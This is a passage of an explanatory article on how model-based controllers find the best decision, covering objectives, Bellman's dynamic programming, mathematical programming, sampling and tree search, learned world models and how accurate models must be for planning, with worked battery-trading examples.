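Wang and colleagues distinguish a missing cost from one that the program underestimates. If the score has no term for wear, someone has to add one, but if the term is there and the model predicts too little wear, the prediction needs correcting.

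An objective can include the right goal but measure progress towards it badly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested different objectives with the same world model. With the published objective, the planner reached goals 25 steps away in 94% of trials, but goals 100 steps away in only 26%. With a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, it succeeded in 98% of trials at both distances. The best objective also depended on how accurate the model was. With a less accurate model, the planner reached the farther goals in only 34% of trials using the learned estimate, but in 70% using a simpler measure based on position.

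Flawed objectives were common in research on self-driving cars a few years ago, and may still be. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises such functions for how they combine conflicting aims and for ignoring the driving situation. Neither paper measures how often commercial systems have these problems.

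Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can fully translate a developer's intentions into a formula, so some error is inevitable. They are writing about general-purpose AI, and their argument is weaker for a battery, whose owner can compare the objective with the accounts and add what is missing.

### Where objectives come from

Engineers often choose the terms and weights in the score by hand, run the system and adjust the weights until they like the result. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of learned building control that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial and error.

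Using prices avoids some of this guesswork. The battery's owner can compare electricity with wear because both have a cost in euros. But many harms have no market price, and prices reflect what people can afford as well as what they need.

A program can also learn its objective from people's behaviour, through *inverse reinforcement learning*. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city. If the robot infers that the expert prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan routes on streets where the expert never drove, which it couldn't do by copying the expert's turns.

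Different objectives can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a trader buys at 20 euros per MWh and sells at 80, but skips a chance to buy at 30 and sell at 50. Any wear cost between 20 and 60 euros per MWh would explain this, and so would a dislike of trading more than once a day. Some methods deal with this ambiguity by choosing the objective that requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the demonstrations show.

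Another approach is to ask people which of two outcomes they prefer and fit scores to their answers. A common formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the scores. If people choose A 73% of the time, its score is 1 point higher. The scores can cover things that have no price, but only if the people comparing the outcomes can see and understand them.

### Several people, one number

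An objective often has to represent people who want different things. Suppose two tenants share a heating system. Plan A leaves one comfortable and gives the other 5 degree-hours of discomfort, while plan B gives each of them 3. Plan A has the lower total, 5 against 6, but plan B is better for whoever is worse off.

One argument for using a single number is that the controller can carry out only one plan, so it has to favour someone whether or not anybody writes down the trade-off. A formula at least applies the same trade-off every time, and the tenants can inspect it. The economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument in 1955. He proved that a group's objective must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the members and the group all follow the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is.

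Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, however. Somebody has to decide how one tenant's discomfort compares with the other's, and that is a moral judgement even if it appears in the software as a technical setting. A total also doesn't show who is worse off. If the weights come from what people would pay, poorer people count for less. Some critics also think certain harms to one person are wrong however much others gain.

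Setting a separate limit for each person meets part of this objection. A limit of 4 degree-hours per tenant would rule out plan A. Scoring each plan by its worst-off tenant would also select plan B, but in a large building that rule could make a hundred people colder to keep one person slightly warmer. The tenants could instead look at the possible trade-offs in advance and agree on the weights, but only for interests that the objective represents separately. The house that Liebeskind and colleagues simulated has five occupants but a single comfort range, so disagreements between the occupants can't affect the score.

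## How does it find the best decision?

The simplest method is to simulate every plan. This is easy for the battery's four hours, because there are only 81 plans, of which 29 are permitted. Each extra hour triples the total and multiplies the number of permitted plans by about 2.4. Over 24 hours there are 282 billion plans, of which 1.3 billion are permitted. If the system made a decision every five minutes instead of every hour, a day would have about 10¹¹⁰ permitted plans, far more than any computer could simulate.

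However, many of these plans reach the same state partway through. A controller has 1 MWh after two hours whether it buys and then waits or waits and then buys. Its later choices and prices are the same either way, so the program needs to work out the best continuation only once.

### Working backwards from the last hour

Bellman's dynamic programming uses this overlap. It relies on the *principle of optimality*, which is that the rest of an optimal plan must also be optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, if there were a better continuation, switching to it would improve the whole plan.

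Let Vₜ(x) be the most that the system can still earn from step t onwards if it starts in state x. Bellman's equation is

Vₜ(x) = max over u of { r(x, u) + Vₜ₊₁(f(x, u)) }

The program tries each decision u, adds the immediate reward to the value of the state that the decision leads to, and keeps the highest total. For the battery, this becomes

Vₜ(c) = max over a of { −pₜa + Vₜ₊₁(c + a) }

The calculation starts at the end of the day, when leftover electricity is worth nothing. In hour 4 the controller can sell 1 MWh for 80 euros if it has any, so a charge of 1 or 2 is worth 80 and an empty battery is worth 0. The program then uses those values to fill in hour 3, and so on back to hour 1. Each cell shows the most the controller can still earn and the decision that earns it:

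| Charge at start of hour | Hour 1 (price 30) | Hour 2 (price 20) | Hour 3 (price 50) | Hour 4 (price 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MWh | **80, buy** | 60, buy | 30, buy | 0, wait |
| 1 MWh | 110, wait | **110, buy** | 80, wait | **80, sell** |
| 2 MWh | 140, sell | 130, wait | **130, sell** | 80, sell |

For example, with 1 MWh stored in hour 2, waiting is worth 80, buying is worth −20 + 130 = 110 and selling is worth 20 + 30 = 50, so the program enters 110 and "buy". The bold cells show the optimal plan, which earns 80 euros starting with an empty battery.

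Each hour has seven permitted combinations of charge and decision, so the program makes 28 calculations for four hours and 168 for a whole day, instead of simulating 1.3 billion plans. The table is also a policy, so if a fault left the battery empty after the first hour, the controller could look up the next decision without planning again.

When disturbances are random, the program averages over them:

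Vₜ(x) = max over u of E[ r(x, u, w) + Vₜ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) ]

Gammelli and colleagues work through the example of a shop that can stock two items. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. Each item ordered costs 1, and the shop also pays the square of the gap between stock and demand. Over three periods, the best policy is to order one item when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of this policy is 3.7 if the shelf starts empty.

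The method becomes impractical when the state contains many quantities. If each of n quantities can take M values, the table needs Mⁿ rows for every time step, a problem that Bellman called the *curse of dimensionality*. Batteries that share a grid connection need a joint plan. With three charge levels each, ten batteries have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. A table for a server floor with 50 temperature readings, each rounded to one of ten values, would need 10⁵⁰ rows.

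### Linear, quadratic and mixed-integer programming

A program can avoid the table if the problem has a convenient mathematical form. In *linear programming*, the model, the limits and the objective contain only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The battery problem fits this form if the controller may trade fractions of a megawatt-hour:

maximise −(p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + p₄a₄)

subject to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ, 0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ aₜ ≤ 1

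Ten batteries require ten times as many unknowns as one, rather than 59,049 rows. The program can find the optimum without trying every plan because any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. If a better plan exists, moving a little way towards it improves the score, so a plan that no small change can improve must be the best. In this example, the best plan is the same as before and earns 80 euros.

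*Quadratic programming* also allows squared terms in the objective. Engineers use them to penalise large errors more than small ones, or to discourage abrupt changes. The same argument applies as long as the cost is *convex*, or bowl-shaped. Gammelli and colleagues describe convex costs as a common design for model predictive control.

Suppose that wear on the battery costs 20a² euros each hour, so trading fast is disproportionately harmful. The best plan is then

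aₜ = (45 − pₜ) / 40

where 45 is the average price. The controller buys 0.375 and 0.625 MWh in the first two hours, then sells 0.125 and 0.875. It earns 26.25 euros after wear. Buying twice and selling twice in whole megawatt-hours would now earn nothing, because wear would cost the full 80.

Some decisions can't be divided, such as whether to switch on a machine. *Mixed-integer programming* handles these, usually by *branch and bound*. If the battery has to trade whole megawatt-hours, the program first solves the problem without that rule, which gives the fractional plan above. No whole-number plan can beat that plan's 26.25 euros. The fractional plan buys 0.375 MWh in hour 1, so the program splits the problem into two branches, one where the battery buys 1 MWh in that hour and one where it buys nothing.

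The branch that buys in hour 1 can earn at most 15.63 euros, even with fractions allowed in the later hours. Buying once at 20 and selling once at 80 earns 20 euros after wear, so once the program has found that plan, it can discard every plan that buys in hour 1. The other branch can earn at most 22.50 euros, so if the program had to stop there, its plan would be within 2.50 euros of the best.

In the worst case, branch and bound discards very few possibilities, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of whole-number decisions. In practice, it often discards most possibilities early.

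### Gradient methods

Many models are curved, so the argument from mixtures of plans no longer applies. If the model and objective are smooth, the program can still calculate how a small change in each decision would affect the score. It simulates a plan, then works backwards from the end. If g(t) is the effect on the score of a small change in the state at step t, then

g(t) = ∂r/∂x + g(t+1) × ∂f/∂x

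effect of changing u(t) = ∂r/∂u + g(t+1) × ∂f/∂u

The first term in each line is the immediate effect, and the second is the effect through later states. One forward pass and one backward pass give the effects of all the decisions, however many there are. The program then moves every decision slightly in the direction that improves the score, simulates the new plan and repeats.

Gammelli and colleagues describe a faster method, the *iterative linear quadratic regulator*. Near the current plan, it replaces the curved model with a straight-line one and the cost function with a quadratic one. It solves this easier problem exactly, simulates the improved plan with the original model and makes a new approximation around the result. The approximation is accurate only near the current plan, so engineers often limit how far the plan can change in one round.

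These methods find a *local optimum*, a plan that no small change can improve. If a car's first plan passes an obstacle on the left, small changes will not turn it into a plan that passes on the right, since the plans in between hit the obstacle. The result can therefore depend on the first plan. Starting from many different plans makes a bad result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Sampling plans

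Other planners only need to be able to simulate a plan and score it. The model can have jumps in it, or be a piece of software whose inner workings the planner has no access to. The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, works in rounds:

1. Draw a few hundred plans at random from a bell curve for each decision.
2. Simulate and score them all.
3. Keep the best, often the top 10%.
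4. Move the centre of each bell curve to the average of the plans kept, and set its width to their spread.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Early rounds search widely, and later ones concentrate on whatever has worked. *Progress-JEPA* (2026), a study of robot planning, uses an improved version of this method. This version draws random decisions that vary smoothly over time, carries the best plans into the next round and changes the bell curves only part of the way each time.

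*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) also simulates random variations on a plan, but uses all of them instead of discarding the worst. It takes a weighted average in which a plan with cost Cᵢ has a weight proportional to

e^(−Cᵢ/λ)

The number λ, which engineers call the *temperature*, controls how strongly the average favours good plans. At a temperature of 0.5, a plan whose cost is 1 lower than another's gets about 7.4 times as much weight.

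Averaging can fail when there are two different good solutions. Half the best plans may pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and their average may drive straight into it. *Progress-JEPA* includes the current average among the plans it scores, so the search can detect this failure.

### Tree search

In a board game, each move changes which moves are possible next, and a small change to a plan can make it illegal. Programs for such games search a tree of possible moves instead. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, explores the promising branches more deeply than the others. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of

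Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position. P is a neural network's initial estimate of how promising the move is, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1, and the search has tried move A ten times, with an average result of 0.6, and move B once, with a result of 0.5. P is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Move A scores 0.69 and move B scores 1.33, so the search tries B next.

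When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the program updates the average value of each move that led to it. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. The network also trained on the search results, which made it better at guiding later searches.

AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so its model has no errors. Its successor, MuZero, learns a model from experience and uses it to search. The search uses only the rewards, the value of the position and which moves are promising, so the model predicts those and not what the board will look like.

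### Policies trained inside the model

A system can also do most of its computation before it has to make a decision. Dreamer, a family of learning programs, trains a neural network on rollouts from a world model, adjusting the network so that its decisions lead to better simulated results. In operation, the network produces a decision almost immediately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with model predictive control, which does its computation at decision time, and recommends short rollouts while the world model is still inaccurate.

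The disadvantage is that a policy normally suits only the objective it was trained on. If the battery's owner doubles the cost of wear, a planner can use the new figure in its next calculation, but a trained policy usually needs more training.

A newer approach gives the model's source code to an AI coding agent and asks it to write a policy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's Codex on games and control tasks in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026). Codex worked out from the code how actions affect later states and rewards, wrote a program of decision rules and, in some tasks, revised it after test runs. The finished programs ran without a language model and matched or outperformed policies from conventional trial-and-error training, but took much less experience to produce. The agent must be able to read the simulator's code,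 which rules out most world models because their predictions come from millions of learned numbers.

### Which methods guarantee an optimum?

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every plan | Few possible plans | The model's optimum |
| Dynamic programming | Few possible states | The model's optimum |
| Linear or convex quadratic programming | A linear model and limits, with a linear or bowl-shaped cost | The model's optimum |
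| Mixed-integer programming | The same, but some decisions may be whole numbers | The model's optimum if it finishes, or a limit on the shortfall if it stops early |
| Gradient methods | A smooth model and objective | At best, a local optimum |
| Cross-entropy method, MPPI | A model that can simulate any plan | Nothing in a limited time |
| Tree search | A manageable number of choices at each step | In standard versions, the optimum only as simulations increase without limit |
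| Policy trained in the model | Many rollouts in advance | Usually nothing |

A guarantee that a plan is optimal applies only to the model. An engineer who replaces a nonlinear model with a linear one can get a guaranteed optimum, but the linear model is less accurate. A good plan from the more accurate model may work better in practice, even if it isn't guaranteed to be optimal. Searching longer doesn't always help either, because it can find plans that score well only because of errors in the model.

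### Replanning and the horizon

Model predictive control can use any of these planners. It carries out only the first decision of each plan, but the rest is still useful as a first guess for the next search. The robot in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) starts each search from its previous plan, shifted by one step, and runs only three rounds of the cross-entropy method before it acts.

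The length of the horizon can matter even if every forecast is correct. This is what the battery controller does if it replans every hour:

| Horizon | Hour 1 (30) | Hour 2 (20) | Hour 3 (50) | Hour 4 (80) | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | wait | wait | wait | wait | 0 |
| 2 hours | wait | buy | wait | sell | 60 |
| 3 hours | wait | buy | wait | sell | 60 |
| 4 hours | buy | buy | sell | sell | 80 |

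With a one-hour horizon, the controller never buys, because within that hour a purchase only costs money. With a three-hour horizon, its first plan covers prices of 30, 20 and 50. It can make only one profitable sale, at 50, and the cheapest electricity for that sale costs 20, so it waits. An hour later the price of 80 enters its horizon, but it can no longer buy at 30, and replanning can't recover the 20 euros it lost by waiting.

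A longer horizon takes more computation and requires forecasts further ahead. The controller can instead use a good terminal value. If the one-hour controller adds the values from the dynamic-programming table, waiting in hour 1 scores 60 and buying scores −30 + 110 = 80, so it buys. Repeating this every hour earns the full 80 euros, because the controller then solves Bellman's equation one step at a time. For larger systems, the exact values are as hard to calculate as the optimal plan, so engineers use estimates.

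A controller that plans only a short way ahead can also stay within its limits indefinitely without settling at its target. According to Gammelli and colleagues, engineers usually prevent this with the terminal value and restrictions on the final state.

If the horizon covers the whole task and everything goes as predicted, replanning changes nothing. By the principle of optimality, the rest of the old plan is still the best one. Replanning helps when the horizon is shorter than the task or when something unexpected happens, for example because the model is wrong.

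The faster a system can search, the more often it can replan. The chemical plants that first used model predictive control changed slowly enough for the computers of the 1970s to keep up. Robots now replan this way tens or hundreds of times a second, but planners that use large neural networks as models can be much slower.

### Learning how to improve a plan

The cross-entropy method uses the same update rule for every problem. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network to do the updating instead. Their planner, RP1, starts with a plan in which every action is zero. It simulates the plan with a world model and uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how many steps would remain to the goal. It also calculates gradients, which show how that estimate would change with each action. The updating network takes the plan, the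 estimate and the gradients, and produces a change to the plan. RP1 does this eight times.

The updating network receives no direct information about the current state or the goal, so it can't memorise which actions suit which situation. But it can learn when to follow the gradient and when to depart from it. Sommer and Schilling trained it on recorded data by rewarding updates that led to better simulated outcomes.

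They tested RP1 on three simulated tasks using camera images: moving a dot between two rooms, bringing a two-jointed arm to a target position, and picking up a cube with a robot arm and placing it elsewhere. For each decision, RP1 used 9 rollouts and the cross-entropy method used 9,000. These are the success rates with one of the two world models they tried, LeWorldModel:

| Task | RP1 | Cross-entropy, scored by distance | Cross-entropy, scored by critic |
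|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 99% | 13% | 73% |
| Arm, strict accuracy | 95% | 80% | 63% |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 93% | 74% | 80% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 85% | 58% | 78% |

"Distance" here means distance in the world model's internal coordinates. In the two-room task, much of the improvement came from replacing this distance with the critic, which accounts for the detour through the door. With the arm, the critic made the cross-entropy method worse, but RP1 used the same kind of critic and did best.

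A robot that did nothing succeeded in 56% of the nearer cube trials and 45% of the farther ones, so the raw success rates overstate how much the planning methods helped. In the nearer trials, RP1 achieved 83% of the possible improvement over doing nothing, compared with 55% for the cross-entropy method with the critic. RP1 was also ahead in most tests with the other world model, though for nearby goals in the two-room task it scored 98% and the cross-entropy method scored 100%.

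RP1 used a thousandth as many rollouts as the cross-entropy method, but the speedup was smaller because a graphics processor can run many rollouts at once. On the cube task, RP1 planned 13 times faster when one planner had the processor to itself, and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared it. The thousandfold difference in rollouts also depends on how many the cross-entropy method was given. Sommer and Schilling took the number, 9,000, from earlier work and did not test whether fewer would have been enough.

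RP1 needs new training for each world model and goal distance, whereas the cross-entropy method works with a new model immediately. RP1's training used only recorded data, but choosing the best version of the planner took 43,200 simulated trials for each combination of task, world model and goal distance.

RP1 also learned to exploit mistakes in its world model. In some failed cube trials, the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even though the grasp missed. Sommer and Schilling retrained the model on RP1's own trials, including failures, and then retrained the planner. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For the nearer goals, success rose from 93% to 95% with LeWorldModel and from 85% to 93% with the other model.

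## Where does the model come from, and when is it good enough to decide with?

An engineer can write down the rule for the battery's charge without any data, because it only adds the electricity that goes in and subtracts the electricity that comes out. Stock levels and bank balances work the same way. Other models come from physical laws, such as Newton's second law for a drone or the conservation of energy for a heated room. Equations like these also apply in conditions that nobody has recorded, as long as their assumptions hold.

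Most of them contain numbers that the theory does not supply. Newton's law does not give the drone's mass, for example, and a real battery loses some of the energy it takes in. Estimating a model from measurements is called *system identification*. Suppose the charge rises by η for each megawatt-hour bought, and purchases of 1, 1 and 0.5 MWh raise it by 0.93, 0.89 and 0.45 MWh. The method of least squares picks the η with the smallest total squared error. If u is the amount bought and y is the rise in charge, that is

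η = Σ uᵢyᵢ / Σ uᵢ² = 2.045 / 2.25 ≈ 0.91

A controller that ignored the loss would expect to earn 80 euros from buying twice and selling twice, but would earn only 68, because it could sell only 0.91 MWh for each MWh bought. Its model would still be good enough for this decision, because the controller would choose the best plan anyway. The second cycle buys at 30 and sells at 50, which is profitable whenever η is above 0.6.

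In a world model, a neural network learns the whole rule for predicting what happens next, not just a few numbers in it. This is useful when nobody can write the equations, such as when the system observes its surroundings through a camera. However, the network needs far more data and may predict poorly in situations unlike those it learned from.

### Three hours of experiments and a week of records

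The server-floor controller that Lazic and colleagues built at Google in 2018 used system identification. Its model was linear:

x(t) = Σ Aₖ x(t−k) + Σ Bₖ u(t−k) + C d(t−1), with k running from 1 to 5

Here x is the state, u is the fan and valve settings, d is the disturbances, and A, B and C are tables of numbers to estimate. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses data from the previous two and a half minutes. A straight-line approximation worked well enough over the narrow range in which the server floor operates, although a real server floor is not linear.

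The team used the building's layout to reduce how much the model had to learn. Each sensor reading could depend only on nearby cooling units, and parts of the floor with the same layout shared coefficients.

The program started with a model that predicted no change. For three hours it moved every fan and valve up and down at random, in small steps and within a safe range taken from past operation, and updated the model after each reading. Once it was in control, it learned only from readings it had predicted badly. Otherwise, data from long periods without change would have far outnumbered the informative data.

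Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others, letting each run the floor for about a day. The cost in this table combines fan power and water use and has no unit:

| Training data | Average cost | Average cost close to target conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random experiments | 115.9 | 110.2 |
| A week of records from the existing controllers | 116.6 | 117.9 |
| Three hours of always using the settings that looked best so far | 139.9 | 140.4 |

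The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of experiments, yet the overall costs of those two controllers were almost equal. However, they did not hold the temperature equally close to its target, and conditions differed between the two days, so the last column includes only the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets. In that column, the model from the experiments was 6.5% cheaper. It was also the cheapest in all four combinations of warmer or cooler water and higher or lower server load. However, the test covered only one floor, with about one day per model.

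The team also compared its controller with the existing ones, which each managed a single cooling unit. With the same targets, the new controller's cost was 116.7, against 142.2 for the existing controllers, although they were cheaper when the water was cool and the load low. The financial saving was 6%, or 9% when the new controller directly regulated the air temperature at the servers. Lazic and colleagues wrote that longer trials were needed to measure the savings precisely. Their method needed a few hours to set up the cooling control of a new floor, which usually took weeks.

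### "What usually follows?" and "What if we did this?"

The existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. Their records therefore show air temperature following water temperature, but contain little about the effect of opening a valve further.

A simplified server room shows how misleading such records can be. Suppose the servers raise the temperature by L degrees in each step and the fans lower it by F:

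T(t+1) = T(t) + L(t) − F(t)

A good controller sets F equal to L, so the room stays at 25°C all day while the fan speed changes. A model fitted to these records could predict 25°C at every step and never be wrong. But a planner using that model to save electricity would switch the fans off, because the model predicts 25°C whatever the fans do.

Adding the servers' heat to the model would not solve this. F always equals L in the records, so an equation in which both effects are five times as strong, or zero, fits the records as perfectly as the correct one. We can identify the correct equation only from data in which the fan speed sometimes departs from the usual rule.

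P(y | u) is the probability of an outcome y in cases where u happened. P(y | do(u)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of y if someone makes u happen. A planner needs the second probability, though a forecaster may need only the first. The two are equal if u was chosen at random, which is why random experiments are informative. Ordinary records can also be enough if the model includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if people or controllers made different decisions in similar situations.

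Experimenting with random settings wastes energy and may damage equipment. A hospital could not try treatments at random the way Google moved its fans. Random actions may also never reach the situations that matter most, as happened in an experiment described below.

### How a latent world model learns and plans

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a popular approach of training a world model on recorded states and actions, then using it with a planning algorithm to solve new tasks. When the observations are images, the model usually works with a compressed description of them, called a *latent state*.

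One network, the *encoder*, turns each image into a list of numbers z. Another, the *predictor* F, takes z and an action a and predicts the next list. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

‖F(z(t), a(t)) − z(t+1)‖²

the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next latent state. To plan, the program encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It then simulates different plans in latent coordinates and picks the one that ends closest to the goal.

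This training can fail if the encoder turns every image into the same numbers. The prediction error is then zero, but the model contains no information. Researchers call this *collapse*, and one way to prevent it is a penalty that keeps the latent states spread out. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this penalty from LeWorldModel, one of the two world models in the RP1 experiments. Its prediction error became about 10,000 times smaller, but its planning success fell on every task.

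David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term "world model" in 2018 with a program that learned to play a video game inside its own simulation of the game. The Dreamer programs build on this idea. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes the fourth version as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis which found that MuZero's learned model was accurate for the kind of play it had trained on but poor for other ways of playing. A planner needs accurate predictions for both because it has to compare them.

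### V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued for predicting latent states instead of images, in a design called the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. Video alone mostly teaches a model what usually happens next, so Meta then trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC on less than 62 hours of robot recordings that included the robot's actions. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates images. Even 16 seconds is too slow for many robot tasks.

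H-JEPA, from October 2026, stacks several such models. Its developers, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), report in *H-JEPA* that it raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate in a maze from 18% to 73%. The Chinese science newspaper 科技日报 gives the same figures in *世界模型* (2026).

Each level of H-JEPA has its own encoder and predictor, and each step covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level plans towards the final goal in a few long steps. The first state in its plan becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which produces the robot's movements. The program carries out the start of the plan and then plans again from a new image.

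Training encourages each level to keep what it can predict over its own time step. The robot's legs swing back and forth much faster than its position changes, so the upper levels lose most of the information about its legs but keep its position in the maze. This makes distance at the upper levels a better measure of progress.

| Levels | Success in the maze |
|---|---|
| 1 (LeWorldModel) | 18% |
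| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 63% |

These are averages over three training runs, each tested on 50 tasks. To find out why the extra levels helped, Zhang and colleagues planned only at the bottom level of the two-level model but measured distance to the goal in the second level's coordinates. That alone gave a 31% success rate. A hierarchical planner whose levels all shared the same coordinates also did better than a single level, but the three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as that planner.

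Extra levels did not always help. The three-level model did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough long sequences for training.

The researchers also trained H-JEPA on videos of real robot arms in many different rooms. At first the model was useless, because it encoded the room, which is easy to predict, but not the arm. They fixed this by also training it to infer the action between two consecutive latent states, so it had to keep information about whatever the actions changed. They tested the model by comparing its planned paths with those of human operators, and have not yet used it to control a physical robot.

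### Genie 4 and language models as simulators

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate video of a world that a user can move around in. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes Genie 3 as a general-purpose world model that can generate diverse, interactive environments. Its successor, Genie 4, came out on 27 October 2026 and adds sound. Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). A user might walk around a castle and come back to find an extra tower.

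That may not matter much in a game, but a planner needs a tool left on a table to still be there later in the rollout. The Chinese article summarises a classification by the company World Labs in which a *renderer* outputs images, a *simulator* outputs shapes and physical states, and a *planner* outputs actions. A renderer's images can be convincing even when the underlying state is wrong.

A language model can also act as a simulator. In 2024, Yu Gu and colleagues tried this for programs that carry out tasks on websites. The language model describes in words what would probably happen after each possible click and scores each description, and the program makes the click with the best score. This avoids trying out clicks that can't be undone, such as placing an order. But the descriptions come from general knowledge about websites, so they can be wrong about a site that works in an unusual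 way. Wang and colleagues point out that such research has not measured which parts of a prediction the decision used.

### How accurate does a model have to be?

A planner needs to rank the best plan first, but it can do that without predicting every score correctly. In the original battery example, the best plan earns 80 euros and the next best earns 60. If every prediction is off by less than 10 euros, half the gap, the controller is certain to choose the best plan.

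A model with larger errors can still lead to the better decision. Suppose the true figures for the two plans are 80 and 60 euros. One model predicts 110 and 90, and another predicts 69 and 71. The first is off by 30 euros on each plan but leads to the right choice, while the second is off by only 11 and leads to the wrong one. The second model would still score better on a standard measure of prediction error.

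### Do realistic videos help?

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested image and video generators by whether they helped a simulated agent complete tasks. The agent proposes several plans, the generator shows what each would lead to, and a scoring program picks one. The agent carries out the chosen plan, looks again and repeats. The four tasks were identifying a partly hidden object, finding the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building and moving objects with a robot arm.

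The generators usually helped. In the identification task, an agent guided by a vision-language model was right 50% of the time without a generator and 65% of the time with the best one, and it needed about four steps instead of six. In the photograph task, two of the generators raised success from 35% to 40%, only seven more successes in 144 trials.

Whether the video followed the proposed actions mattered more to the results than how realistic it looked. Further training on examples of actions and their outcomes also helped more than switching to a better generator. After such training, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers) raised a simple rule-based agent's success at identification from 39% to 61%, while one with 14 billion raised it to 63%.

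These results come from simulators and from generators that were current in 2025. In the identification task, the agent also used the generated images as extra views of the object, so some of the improvement may have come from those views rather than from better planning.

### The LeWorldModel reproduction

The two-room model that Singh rebuilt was LeWorldModel, and the comparison of three versions of it tests prediction accuracy more directly. This table gives the full results, with 50 trials in each cell. An error of 1 is what a model would get by predicting that nothing moves:

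| Version | One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| The developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

At the longer distance, with 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate versions finished farther from the goal on average than random actions did (117 and 123 units, compared with 111), but they reached some of the goals and random actions reached none. The more accurate versions tended to overshoot. The least accurate version finished 41 units away on average. With 150 steps allowed, the most accurate version finished about as far away as random actions did.

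Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to choose more extreme actions, but did not test this. Another possible explanation is the number of input frames, since the two versions that overshot used the last three frames and the other used only one. Each version was also trained only once.

Other results in the same study show how easily such comparisons can change. When the goals were chosen differently, the success rate of the developers' version fell from 84% to 8%, even though it had three times as many steps. In another test, one version reached 79% of goals in the same room but 40% of equally distant goals behind the wall. This difference disappeared with the corrected version.

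Singh first tested planning in a low-resolution copy of the environment that, to a person, looked almost identical to the original. Every result was worse than random. The encoder placed the copy's images 25 times further from the training images than the training images were from one another. The usual check tests whether the dot's position can be read from the latent state. Its score stayed nearly perfect throughout because it used images from the original environment.

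### Which errors affect the decision?

Wang and colleagues built a small test in which they could control where a model's errors occurred. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as the position of a wandering object. They took a perfect model and added random errors to each group of numbers.

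Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The model with errors only in the distractions reached the goal in 97% of trials, as often as the perfect model, while the one with large errors in the numbers that mattered reached it in 37%.

They proposed measuring *decision-relevant prediction error*:

(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝⱼ(t) − sⱼ(t))²

Here ŝⱼ is the prediction for number j, sⱼ is its true value, and H is the number of steps. The weight wⱼ is zero if number j does not affect the decision. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between this measure and success was −0.84, compared with −0.25 for total error. A value of −1 would mean that a model with more error always did worse.

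The weights depend on the task. In a second version of the test, a colour that had been a distraction showed which of two goals was safe. A model with errors in that colour succeeded 97% of the time in the first version but 82% in the second.

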